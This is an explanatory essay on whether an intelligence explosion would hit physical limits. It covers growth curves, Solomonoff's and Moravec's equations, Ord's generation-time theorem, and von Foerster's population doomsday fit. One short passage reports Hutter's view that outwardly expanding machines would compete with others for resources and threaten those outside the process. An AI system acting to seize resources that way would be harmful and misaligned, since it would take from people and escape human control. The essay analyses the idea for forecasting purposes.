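# Will Computation Run Out of Material? What Singularity Forecasts Say About the End of Intelligence Growth

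## What singularity forecasts say and what could stop the growth

A technological singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence improves so fast that earlier trends no longer predict what follows. The usual mechanism is an intelligence explosion, in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. Most forecasters who use the word "singularity" do not mean that anything becomes infinite. Computers are made of matter, use energy and take time for every step, so anyone who forecasts runaway growth should explain where it ends. The two texts that later forecasters cite most contain very little explanation of this.

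### Good and Vinge on the time afterwards

The British statistician Irving John Good, a colleague of Alan Turing's in wartime codebreaking, predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better machine (*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, 1959). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), the version that people quote, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could, and Good concluded that human intelligence would fall far behind.

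This argument does not determine how long each round of design takes, how much hardware it needs or how many rounds there are. Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He also predicted that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way", according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*. Most of the chapter is about meaning, recall and the behaviour of groups of neurons, and no section heading concerns the period after the explosion.

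He had thought about a ceiling, though of a different kind. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, allowed that machines might turn out to be superb at retrieving information and translating languages, yet uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. That is a bet about whether machines can become clever in the first place, and the supply of matter has no bearing on it. A footnote comes closer to a limit on size: a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might meet insuperable problems of organisation. Good raised the idea in order to explain why people are not more intelligent than they are, and then preferred other explanations. (His dates were poor. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for all this, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000.)

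Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good never used the word "singularity". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge did the most to attach it to machine intelligence. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) applied it to the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the process "an exponential runaway", but he also expected each generation of minds to create the next on a shorter time scale than the last, which is faster than strictly exponential growth.

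Vinge wrote of the months after the singularity, "I have only analogies to point to", and compared them to the rise of humankind. In his paper, hardware performance levels off only in the future where no singularity happens. He attributes this to a failure to automate design work and does not mention materials as a cause. He later argues that a mind that lives indefinitely must keep growing or it will come to resemble a tape loop. He imagines lifetimes as long as the universe can survive, but does not say where the matter for a mind's growth would come from.

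Neither Good nor Vinge argued that the growth would go on forever or that it would reach a physical limit. Ray Kurzweil's later forecast, that intelligence will fill the universe, is much more specific. Going further than Good and Vinge did requires deciding what kind of growth is under discussion.

### Which curves reach infinity

Growth described as "faster and faster" can follow several curves with different long-term outcomes. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. In double exponential growth, the exponent grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite span. For example, doubling times of two years, one year, six months, three months and so on add up to four years. Logistic growth starts out like exponential growth and levels off at a ceiling.

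The table below starts each curve at 1 and has it reach 2 after two years. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

| Years | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 40 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | infinite | 4.0 |
| 10 | 32 | 2.1 billion | no meaningful value | 25 |
| 20 | 1,024 | about 10^308 | no meaningful value | 92 |

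Only the hyperbolic curve has a finite-time singularity, a date at which the equation's value becomes infinite. The double exponential becomes extremely large but is finite on every date. The hyperbolic column uses the formula 4/(4 − *t*), with *t* in years, which is negative after year 4. Any real quantity that has followed such a curve must therefore leave it before the singularity date.

One exponent separates exponential from hyperbolic growth. Suppose that a quantity *x* grows at the rate

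$$\frac{dx}{dt} = k x^{p}$$

where *k* sets the pace and *p* measures how strongly the quantity feeds back on its own growth. If *p* = 1, growth is exponential. If *p* is greater than 1, then *x* becomes infinite at time

$$t^{*} = \frac{1}{(p-1)\,k\,x_0^{\,p-1}}$$

where $x_0$ is the starting value. The hyperbolic column has *p* = 2 and *k* = 1/4, which gives four years. The exponent need not be anywhere near 2. Take the exponential column, keep its initial growth rate and raise *p* from 1 to 1.1, and the equation reaches infinity after about 29 years. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, came to the same view from a review of many models: even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. This makes infinities cheap to obtain on paper, and a forecast that contains one deserves less awe than it tends to get.

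The logistic column matches the exponential column to one decimal place at year 4, and the two are still fairly close at year 10, at 25 and 32 respectively. Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Singularity: Generation gap*, a mailing-list post, described technology as this kind of S-shaped curve, which can look exponential just before its steepest point and flattens out at the limit of technology. Early data fit both curves about equally well, so a good fit to past growth is poor evidence about where the limit is.

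### Compute, software and intelligence

Forecasters most often use such a curve to plot compute, which means computing resources, measured in operations per second or in total operations. They count its growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, each equal to about 3.3 doublings. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. If a laboratory gets ten times as many chips and finds an algorithm that needs a tenth of the operations for the same result, its effective compute grows by two OOMs.

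Only one of those two OOMs required extra material. A physical ceiling on operations per second therefore does not by itself determine where effective compute stops growing, because software can keep improving on the same machines. Software presumably has a limit too, since most tasks need some minimum number of operations, but that limit is mathematical and adding matter would not change it.

Intelligence also does not rise in proportion to compute. Suppose a program plays a board game by checking every sequence of moves, with about 30 legal moves in each position. Looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by 30, so a thousandfold increase in compute lets it look only roughly two moves further. Better programs search more cleverly, but the example shows how a large increase in compute can produce a small improvement in ability. Vinge illustrated the point with a dog's mind running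 at very high speed, which might live through a thousand years without reaching one human insight.

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University and ETH Zürich, examines this gap in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of software minds on a computer that keeps getting faster. If the extra compute speeds up the minds and their virtual surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice no change, except that the world outside seems to slow down. If it adds inhabitants instead, each one stays as clever as before. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems to know more than a single ant, but Hutter sees no clear sign that its intelligence keeps rising as it grows. Speeding up a mind relative to its surroundings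 is more promising, because the mind can think more between events. Even then, there may be a limit to what it can extract from a fixed amount of information.

Computation could grow by many orders of magnitude while intelligence grows much less, which is a separate point from Hutter's argument that intelligence may have its own ceiling. Hutter thinks a large gain in intelligence is implausible once hardware stops growing, even with better algorithms, but he offers no calculation to support this judgement. If he is right, the intelligence explosion would more or less end when hardware stops growing.

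### Inward and outward growth

The total capacity of a stock of computers is their mass multiplied by the operations per second that each kilogram delivers, so increasing either one increases capacity. Hutter describes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter turns into more and more efficient computers, and an outward explosion, in which a growing amount of matter turns into computers of fixed efficiency. Present-day growth mixes the two, since manufacturers make both more computers and faster ones.

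Inward growth stops at computronium, Hutter's term for the theoretically best possible computer per unit of matter. Outward growth stops when no accessible, convertible matter remains, and Hutter leaves open whether "accessible" means the Earth, the galaxy or the universe. If the stock of matter is finite and there is a best way to use it, total computation has a maximum, which is the mass of that matter multiplied by the performance of computronium per unit of mass. This is the clearest form of the claim that computation will run out of material.

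Inward growth could take place inside one building. In Hutter's account, the humans outside would see an incomprehensible transformation of matter that eventually resembled a black hole watched from a safe distance. In outward growth, the machines would compete with everyone else for resources, and Hutter regards this growth as a threat to anyone who is not part of it. Computers also cannot spread faster than light, so they can occupy at most a sphere whose radius grows at a constant rate. The sphere's volume grows with the cube of time, which means each eightfold increase takes twice as long as the one before. If matter is spread fairly evenly, outward growth must become slower than exponential long before the matter runs out.

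### Four questions about the limit

Arguments over whether computation will run out of material often go wrong because people confuse four questions: whether a limit exists, how far away it is, which resource limits growth first, and whether growth slows before reaching the limit.

There is little dispute that computation has physical limits. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) noted that modern physics rules out indefinite doubling, and that a finite supply of energy would stop it even if physics were classical. Hutter grants that some physical theories, taken in isolation, allow infinite computation in finite time, but thinks modern physics as a whole poses severe barriers to it. Neither thinks these limits refute the singularity. Hutter argues that today's computers are so far from the limits that a planet made of computronium would still reasonably approximate a singularity.

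The size of the ultimate limit on computing power affects the date of reaching it less than one might expect. Hutter puts the historical doubling time of computing power at 1.5 years. At that pace a tenfold increase takes about five years, so an estimate of the limit that is wrong by a factor of a thousand moves the date by only 15 years. Hyperbolic growth should reach the limit at almost the same moment whatever its size, since the hyperbolic curve in the table passes 1,000 about a day and a half before its final date and one million about two minutes before it. Steady exponential growth would take decades or centuries to reach the limit, and anyone who expects it has to say what happens in that time.

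Something other than matter may limit growth first, and counting the atoms in the galaxy would not reveal that limit. Each operation needs a device, energy and a way to remove heat, and the scarcest of these limits the rate of computation even if the others are plentiful. In Vinge's failed singularity, the missing input is design work. Hutter agrees with Chalmers that the most likely obstacle to a singularity is disinclination, a lack of will to continue, though he does not consider it very likely.

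Growth can also slow while the ultimate limit is still remote. Hutter accepts that engineering difficulties may stop the process well short of computronium, in which case the outcome might be one more shift to a faster growth rate, or something less spectacular than that. World population is a case where a hyperbolic trend did give way early. *Singularity as phase transition*, *Singularity as phase transition* (2011)

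A blog essay reported that the population trend was already breaking down long before the date at which its equation became infinite, mostly because fertility rates were falling. The planet had not run out of material for more people.

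## Solomonoff's model of infinite progress and its successors

Good did not say how long each round of machine design would take. Twenty years later Ray Solomonoff, who had worked on machine learning since the 1950s, wrote equations for the process. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) starts from the observation that computing gets cheaper because people work on making it cheaper. If AI systems can do this work, then as computing gets cheaper, the same money buys more of them, and they make computing cheaper still.

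### Solomonoff's infinity point

Solomonoff assumed that the price of computing halves every four years while human computer scientists work alone, and that the pace of this decline is proportional to the number of researchers, human or artificial. Let *c* be the size of the research community, *x* the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the rate of spending on AI researchers. Both *c* and *x* start at 1. Then

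$$\frac{dc}{dt} = R\,x \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = A\,c$$

The first equation adds to the community whatever the current spending buys. In the second, *A* is (ln 2)/4, or 0.173, which reproduces the four-year halving when *c* is 1. Twice as many researchers would halve the price in two years. Dividing one equation by the other removes time and gives *x* in terms of *c*, and putting that back into the first equation leaves

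$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A\,(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R$$

Once *c* is large, the squared term dominates and growth is hyperbolic, with an exponent of 2. For any positive *R*, the community becomes infinite at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". If one year's spending at starting prices buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has (*R* = 1), he put the infinity point 4.62 years away. A tenth of that spending gives 11.11 years and a hundredth gives 21.51. (Solving the equation exactly gives 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years, so his printed figures are slightly too long.)

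Oddly, a fixed yearly budget ends up buying an infinite amount of computing in this result, because the price of computing falls to zero. A dollar spent on computers pays for silicon, electricity and factory time, but the equations have no term for any of these.

Solomonoff knew that one of his model's assumptions had to fail. Infinities in science, he wrote, usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations" near the infinity point, and he thought the critical assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. It had fallen because transistors replaced vacuum tubes, then integrated circuits replaced transistors, and then the integrated circuits grew larger. He could see enough new technology coming to continue the trend for several more orders of magnitude. Beyond that he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

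Solomonoff's forecast was much more modest than his equation. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so 10,000 such machines, his stand-in for the computer science community, would cost 100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring this down to 100 million dollars in 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on corresponds to *R* = 0.1, which puts the infinity point at around 2036. He wrote that "infinity is a bit high", but expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, provided the software existed. He thought a general theory of problem solving might take one to fifty years. A hundredfold increase would amount to a million machines, each with the computing power of a human brain. Physics evidently permits that many, since there are already billions of brains on Earth.

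In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff said he might have set the cost of a brain-sized machine too low by a factor of 3 to 10. He also thought he had overestimated the size of machine needed to match the research community, by at least as much. The parts of one large machine share information far better than separate scientists do, so doubling the machine's size should more than double its output. That would make the feedback stronger than in his equations.

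### Two years, one year, six months

The best-known version is simpler. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, posted it to a mailing list in 1996, and Leitl (1996) quoted it line by line in a reply, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*. In this version, computer power doubles every two years. Once the researchers are themselves computers, it doubles every two *subjective* years, because faster researchers finish two years of work sooner. The first doubling after computers reach human equivalence therefore takes two years, the next takes one, and so on. These are the doubling times from the hyperbolic example above, which add up to four years.

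*Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001) opens with the same argument. The blog post *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity* quotes the opening, including the date of 2021 that Yudkowsky calculated from the numbers of the time.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, credits this series to Solomonoff. Solomonoff did have the idea, but his arithmetic is different. His community grows because someone keeps buying machines, whereas the researchers in Yudkowsky's series can get faster without growing in number.

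Unlike Solomonoff's equations, the series also moves in steps, because Yudkowsky's researchers have to finish a doubling before they run any faster. If every small improvement sped them up immediately, their speed *s* would follow *ds*/*dt* = (ln 2/2) *s*² and become infinite after 2.9 years. Waiting for each new machine delays that point by more than a year.

Leitl replied that hardware was already saturating. He wrote that memory bandwidth was hardly rising and that, after one more jump from parallel machines, progress would stop at the limits of printing circuits with light until nanotechnology arrived. Computers have become several orders of magnitude faster since 1996, so his timing was wrong, but he did identify the weak assumption that each doubling takes only research, and the same amount as the last. Ord similarly objects that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of chip performance,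 has needed more and more labour and capital to continue.

Yudkowsky soon conceded much of this. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) described the passage as an illustration of positive feedback and said it was not plausible as an actual scenario, partly because nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. He still considered it a pessimistic projection because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in intelligence beyond speed. He therefore expected the real process to be faster than the series, but did not say where it would stop.

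### Any exponent above 1

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, examined how generous the assumptions must be before an infinity appears. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let *W* stand for the world's knowledge and *V* for computer speed, with *V* = e^*W*. Each addition to knowledge then multiplies speed, as when one discovery halves the work an algorithm needs and another doubles the number of gates on a chip. If humans add knowledge at a steady rate, *V* grows exponentially, which is the ordinary Moore's Law. If computers add knowledge in proportion to their speed, then

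$$\frac{dW}{dt} = V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dV}{dt} = V\,\frac{dW}{dt} = V^2$$

and the solution *V* = −1/*t* rises slowly through negative times and becomes infinite at *t* = 0. In the case he considered most realistic, humans keep working while computers gradually overtake them, so *dW*/*dt* = 1 + *V*. The curve then looks exponential for a long time and still becomes infinite at *t* = 0.

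Moravec thought *V* = e^*W* was "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often replaces old knowledge instead of multiplying its effect, so he tried weaker assumptions. The singularity remained when *V* was the exponential of the square root of *W*, but with *V* = *W* growth was only exponential. He was surprised that the singularity came back with *V* = *W*². He justified the square by assuming that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. This combines the inward and outward growth described earlier, and the outward growth requires an unlimited supply of computers.

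The general case, in which any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, appears in Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He wrote an exponent slightly above 1 as (*n* + 1)/*n* and solved

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^{(n+1)/n}, \qquad x(0) = 1$$

Moving all the *x* terms to one side and integrating gives *n*(1 − *x*^(−1/*n*)) = *t*, and therefore

$$x(t) = \left(\frac{n}{n-t}\right)^{n}$$

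This formula becomes infinite at *t* = *n*. As the exponent approaches 1, *n* grows and the singularity comes later. The formula becomes the exponential e^*t* only in the limit.

The next table converts these results into years, for a quantity that begins by growing at the rate of one doubling every two years.

| Exponent | *n* | Years to the singularity | Growth by the halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|
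| 2 | 1 | 2.9 | 2 times |
| 1.5 | 2 | 5.8 | 4 times |
| 1.1 | 10 | 29 | 1,024 times |
| 1.01 | 100 | 289 | about 10^30 times |

When the exponent is as close to 1 as in the last row, growth can hit a physical ceiling so long before the singularity that the singularity date has no predictive value. Suppose the ceiling lies 30 OOMs above the starting level. With an exponent of 1.01, growth reaches it after about 144 years, when the singularity is still 144 years away. A plain exponential would take about 199 years.

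### Kurzweil's double exponential

Moravec worked through these equations in an exchange with Vinge and Kurzweil, the *Singularity math trialogue* of 2003. Kurzweil preferred an equation that avoids infinity on any finite date. With *k* for knowledge, it reads

$$\frac{dk}{dt} = k\,(1 + \log k)$$

To solve it, let *y* = 1 + log *k*. Then *y* grows at a rate equal to itself, so *y* = e^*t* and *k* = e^(e^*t* − 1), a double exponential. Moravec found the same solution in 2003, and also found that squaring the logarithmic factor brings the singularity back, at *t* = 1.

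According to Ord, Kurzweil justified the equation by separating two effects. The number of researchers contributes the factor *k*. The logarithm comes from each researcher becoming somewhat more productive as the community grows, because researchers learn from one another. Kurzweil believed that the historical data already showed double exponential growth. Ord also quotes Kurzweil's objection to singularities in general, which is that it is hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge "from a finite world".

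That objection also applies to Kurzweil's own equation, which needs a ceiling as much as Moravec's does. If *k* starts with a growth rate of one doubling every two years, it takes about 15 years to pass 10^80, a common estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### Ord's integral test

Ord generalises all of these equations to *dA*/*dt* = *f*(*A*), where *A* measures the capability of AI systems and *f* is any function. (He calls the feedback recursive self-improvement, and includes cases where humans still do most of the work.) Climbing a small distance *dA* takes a time of *dA*/*f*(*A*), so climbing all the way to infinity takes

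$$t^{*} = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

A singularity occurs if this integral is finite and *f* stays positive from *A*₀ upward. For *f*(*A*) = *A*², the integral is 1/*A*₀, which is finite. For *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*, the integral up to *A* grows like log(log *A*), very slowly but without bound, so *A* grows as a double exponential and does not reach infinity in finite time.

Multiplying by further logarithms, as in *A* log *A* log(log *A*), gives triple and quadruple exponentials, still without a singularity. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 makes the integral finite and so produces a singularity. There is therefore a narrow zone between exponential growth and growth with a singularity. Economic models of AI research usually take *f* to be a power of *A*, which eliminates this zone, so any growth faster than exponential looks like growth towards infinity. Ord thinks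 the zone would be only an interesting footnote if feedback were continuous.

### Generation time

An AI system improves its successor in steps, because it has to finish a design, a training run or a chip before the next system can benefit. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are too short to matter, but in AI research they may last months or years.

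Ord calls the length of one trip around the loop the generation time, *T*. In his discrete version of the equation, each loop adds *f*(*A*) to *A*. If *f*(*A*) = *A*², the continuous equation has a singularity, but the discrete version has none and instead grows as a double exponential in the number of loops. Each loop adds a finite amount, and if every loop takes at least some fixed minimum time, only finitely many loops fit before any given date, so *A* is still finite on that date, however fast the improvements grow.

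A singularity therefore requires infinitely many loops in a finite time. Ord's Singularity Theorem gives the exact conditions. If *T*ₙ is the generation time of the *n*th loop and Δ*A*ₙ is the improvement it brings, *A* reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

$$\sum_{n} T_n \text{ is finite} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

Ord names the first requirement the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradoxes about infinitely many steps. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on fail it because their sum has no upper bound. Generation times of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on satisfy it because they add up to about 1.64. The second requirement is much easier to meet, since a constant improvement per loop is enough. Yudkowsky's series satisfies both because each loop takes half as long as the last and doubles the speed.

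Ord concludes that a singularity would come almost entirely from shrinking the generation time. He distinguishes the generation time, which is the length of one loop, from the doubling time, which also depends on how much each loop improves capability. A one-second loop that doubles capability has the same doubling time as a two-second loop that quadruples it. If the improvement per loop keeps growing while the generation time stays fixed, the doubling time can fall towards zero without a singularity.

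Two of his examples show how sharp the boundary is. In the first, generation time falls as 1/*n* and each loop multiplies *A* by 2^*A*, and there is no singularity. In the second, generation time falls as 1/*n*^1.01 and each loop adds only 1/*n*, and there is one. But the first would reach a physical ceiling much sooner. If *A* starts at 1 and the first loop takes one unit of time, *A* passes 10^600 in the first example after four loops, or about two units. In the second, *A* reaches infinity after about 101 units, but halfway there, after some 10^30 loops, it has risen by only about 70.

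Ord acknowledges that his classification depends on what happens as time or capability goes to infinity, and that real growth will stop following the equations before then. He hopes the classification will still be useful in practice, as such classifications often are, but this isn't guaranteed. His analysis of what happens when the generation time stops shrinking is more useful for questions about the supply of matter.

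### A floor of one month

Generation times probably cannot get arbitrarily close to zero. In Ord's examples, a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, better pretraining (the long first stage of training a model) takes months, and a better scaffold (the software that wraps around a model and directs its work) takes seconds. The shortest loops affect only a small part of the system. Ord expects that a model that kept rewriting its own scaffold would soon run out of improvements unless the model also changed.

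Suppose that no doubling in Yudkowsky's series can take less than one month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, which add up to 46.5 months and multiply speed by 32. The sixth would take 0.75 months, but the floor extends it and every later doubling to a month. Growth is then an ordinary exponential, with 12 doublings a year increasing speed 4,096-fold. At month 48, when speed becomes infinite in the original series, it has increased only 64-fold with the floor.

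The table compares floors of different lengths.

| Shortest possible doubling | Doublings before the floor takes over | Years to grow by 10 OOMs | Years to grow by 30 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | never takes over | just under 4 | just under 4 |
| One day | 10 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| One month | 5 | 6.3 | 11.8 |
| One year | 2 | 35 | 101 |

A ceiling 30 OOMs up takes five and a half years longer to reach than a ceiling 10 OOMs up if the floor is one month, and 66 years longer if the floor is one year. The distance to the ceiling matters a great deal for a loop that includes new chip factories, because its floor seems much more likely to be near a year than near a day (Ord's figure for a new lithography technology is decades).

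The calculation makes the optimistic assumption that every loop doubles the speed, however many doublings came before. Ord points out that if each loop added a fixed amount instead of a fixed proportion, growth above the floor would be linear, and even 10 orders of magnitude would take a very long time.

### Six ceilings and a plateau

A floor slows growth but does not end it. For that, Ord turns to ceilings on capability, and he lists six places where an intelligence explosion might level off:

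- Intelligence itself may have limits. Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments to learn about the world, cannot predict some chaotic systems and can lose an unbalanced game.
- There may be a limit to the intelligence obtainable from given resources. The solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and expansion beyond it is slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
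- The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same compute.
- Training data may be missing for some skills, especially knowledge that people cannot easily put into words.
- The first system may have flaws that stall the process before any of these limits applies.

Running out of material is only the second of these, and Ord does not estimate how far away any of them is. Several could stop the growth while nearly all the matter in the solar system was still unused. He also warns against assuming that every explosion ends at the same level. An explosion limited by training data would produce very different machines from one limited by the supply of stars.

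The floor and the ceiling together produce four phases of growth. Human researchers first improve AI at an exponential rate. AI systems then take over more of the work, generation time falls towards machine speed, and growth becomes faster than exponential. When generation time reaches its floor, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much faster rate than before. Finally, capability approaches its ceiling and growth slows, as it does near the top of a logistic curve. In the one-month example, the faster-than-exponential phase lasts for the first 46.5 months and produces five doublings. Growing by 30 OOMs takes about a hundred doublings, so about 95 would come after that phase.

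Ord considers this sequence plausible but does not claim to have shown that it will happen. The sequence assumes a fixed proportional gain per loop and a floor that comes before the ceiling. If the ceiling is only a few doublings up, the fast exponential never starts. Ord does not find slower growth reassuring either, because if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

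### Infinities that need no matter

Whether growth looks exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy reported that the ratings of chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years while computing capacity and algorithm performance grew exponentially, and raised this as a question for singularity theory. Ord notes that Elo, the chess rating scale, is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength. Measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent, the same programs improved exponentially.

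Taking a logarithm can turn an exponential into a straight line, but it cannot remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity. Some other changes of scale can remove one. For example, if a system stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite, but its success rate only reaches 100%. Ord says much the same about the time horizon published by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete half the time. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on a fairly narrow range of computer work.

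A finite machine could reach these infinities, so Kurzweil's remark about a finite world does not rule them out. They would also do little to drive an explosion, since a flawless record does not make the next system arrive sooner. Unlimited effective compute would require far more than a flawless record, and Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make current kinds of AI good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a program can check the answer, and he thinks performance may level off on tasks without such a check.

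### Detecting a ceiling or an explosion

None of these equations can be used to work out where a ceiling lies. The logistic equation includes a ceiling, *K*, but the modeller has to supply its value. Its growth rate is lower than that of a pure exponential by the fraction *A*/*K*, where *A* is capability. When capability is a thousandth of the ceiling, the difference is 0.1%, much too small to see in noisy measurements of AI progress. Yet at 12 doublings a year, capability would reach the ceiling in about ten months if growth did not slow.

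Detecting an explosion is also difficult. Suppose a measure of capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05*t*²), which is faster than any exponential but finite on every date, though it could be mistaken for hyperbolic growth. Ord's integral and his two sums depend on the whole path to infinity, and weak feedback now can give way to strong feedback later, or the reverse. Returns measured over a few years are therefore evidence about an explosion, but they cannot confirm one or rule it out without an assumption about the form of the equation.

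Ord would rather have measurements of the generation time. He suggests that policymakers could require leading AI companies to report it, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows. These reports would show how quickly the generation time is shrinking and whether it has started to approach a lower limit.

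## Von Foerster's doomsday date and forecasts of a slowdown

In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) of the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has just passed, and this is the longest test of a hyperbolic forecast so far.

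### The hyperbola and its date

They started from ordinary population biology, where growth is usually logistic because competition gets worse as numbers rise. This works reasonably well for fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and colleagues thought that humans might be different because they communicate. People who cooperate can act against nature almost as a single player, so a larger population might improve living conditions and grow faster. They therefore made the growth rate per person proportional to $N^{1/k}$, where *N* is the population, and obtained

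$$N(t) = \frac{K}{(t_0 - t)^{k}}$$

Von Foerster and his colleagues found 24 estimates of world population in the literature, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit had $t_0$ = 2026.87, *K* = 1.79 × 10^11 and *k* = 0.99, and the estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve. With *k* so close to 1, the growth exponent is about 2, as in Solomonoff's model, and the population doubles in roughly half the time left before $t_0$. The exact Friday was a joke, since the margin of error on $t_0$ was 5.5 years either way.

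Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that the doomsday date was robust. Charlemagne could have used the same equation to predict it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Run backwards, the equation puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. They admitted this, and explained that the assumption that people communicate is meaningless that far back.

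Technology had kept pace with population for a hundred generations, and von Foerster and his colleagues expected this to continue for at least three more. They therefore wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to keep births equal to deaths. In 1960 this meant halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family.

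### Where population left the curve

The next table compares the equation with actual population. The actual figures up to 1990 come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the 1999 figure comes from Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001).

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
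| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| October 1999 | 6.83 | 6.00 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | under 8 |

Von Foerster's equation underestimated world population for thirty years. In 1970 the population was 13% higher than the equation predicted, so anyone who checked it then might have moved doomsday to an earlier date. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the equation was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and population fell below its predictions only from about 1993.

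The growth rate had peaked much earlier. The equation implies average annual growth of 1.6% in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 2.4% in the 1980s, while Kremer's data show 2.0%, 1.9% and 1.8%. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen puts the peak in the early 1960s, according to UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), while Johansen and Sornette put it in 1970, at 2.1%. Population was so far above the curve by then that the curve did not catch up for another two decades or more.

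The United Nations now expects the world's population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Under von Foerster's equation, the population would have passed that number in early 2009.

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that larger populations grow faster, but gave only a loose argument for it. Kremer, an economist, derived it from two assumptions. First, an invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so if each person has the same chance of inventing something, technology improves in proportion to the number of people. Second, as Malthus held, population rises until income falls back to a level $\bar y$ at which it stops growing. With *A* for technology, *p* for population, *g* for research productivity per person and α for how strongly output depends on labour when land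 is fixed, this gives

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = g\,p, \qquad p = \left(\frac{A}{\bar y}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\dot p}{p} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p$$

The dots mark rates of change. The relative growth rate of population is proportional to population itself, so the absolute growth rate is proportional to population squared. This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back to one million BC. Each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about 0.52 percentage points higher. Von Foerster's curve implies about 0.53, but this agreement is only weak confirmation because the two studies cover much of the same history.

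Kremer's second test compares the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from one another around 10,000 BC. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest by 1500, and Kremer finds that the technological ranking follows land area exactly. He puts the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 24, which isn't overwhelming evidence. His model also does badly on the Americas, where it predicts about 0.06 people per square kilometre in 1500 against an estimate of 0.36.

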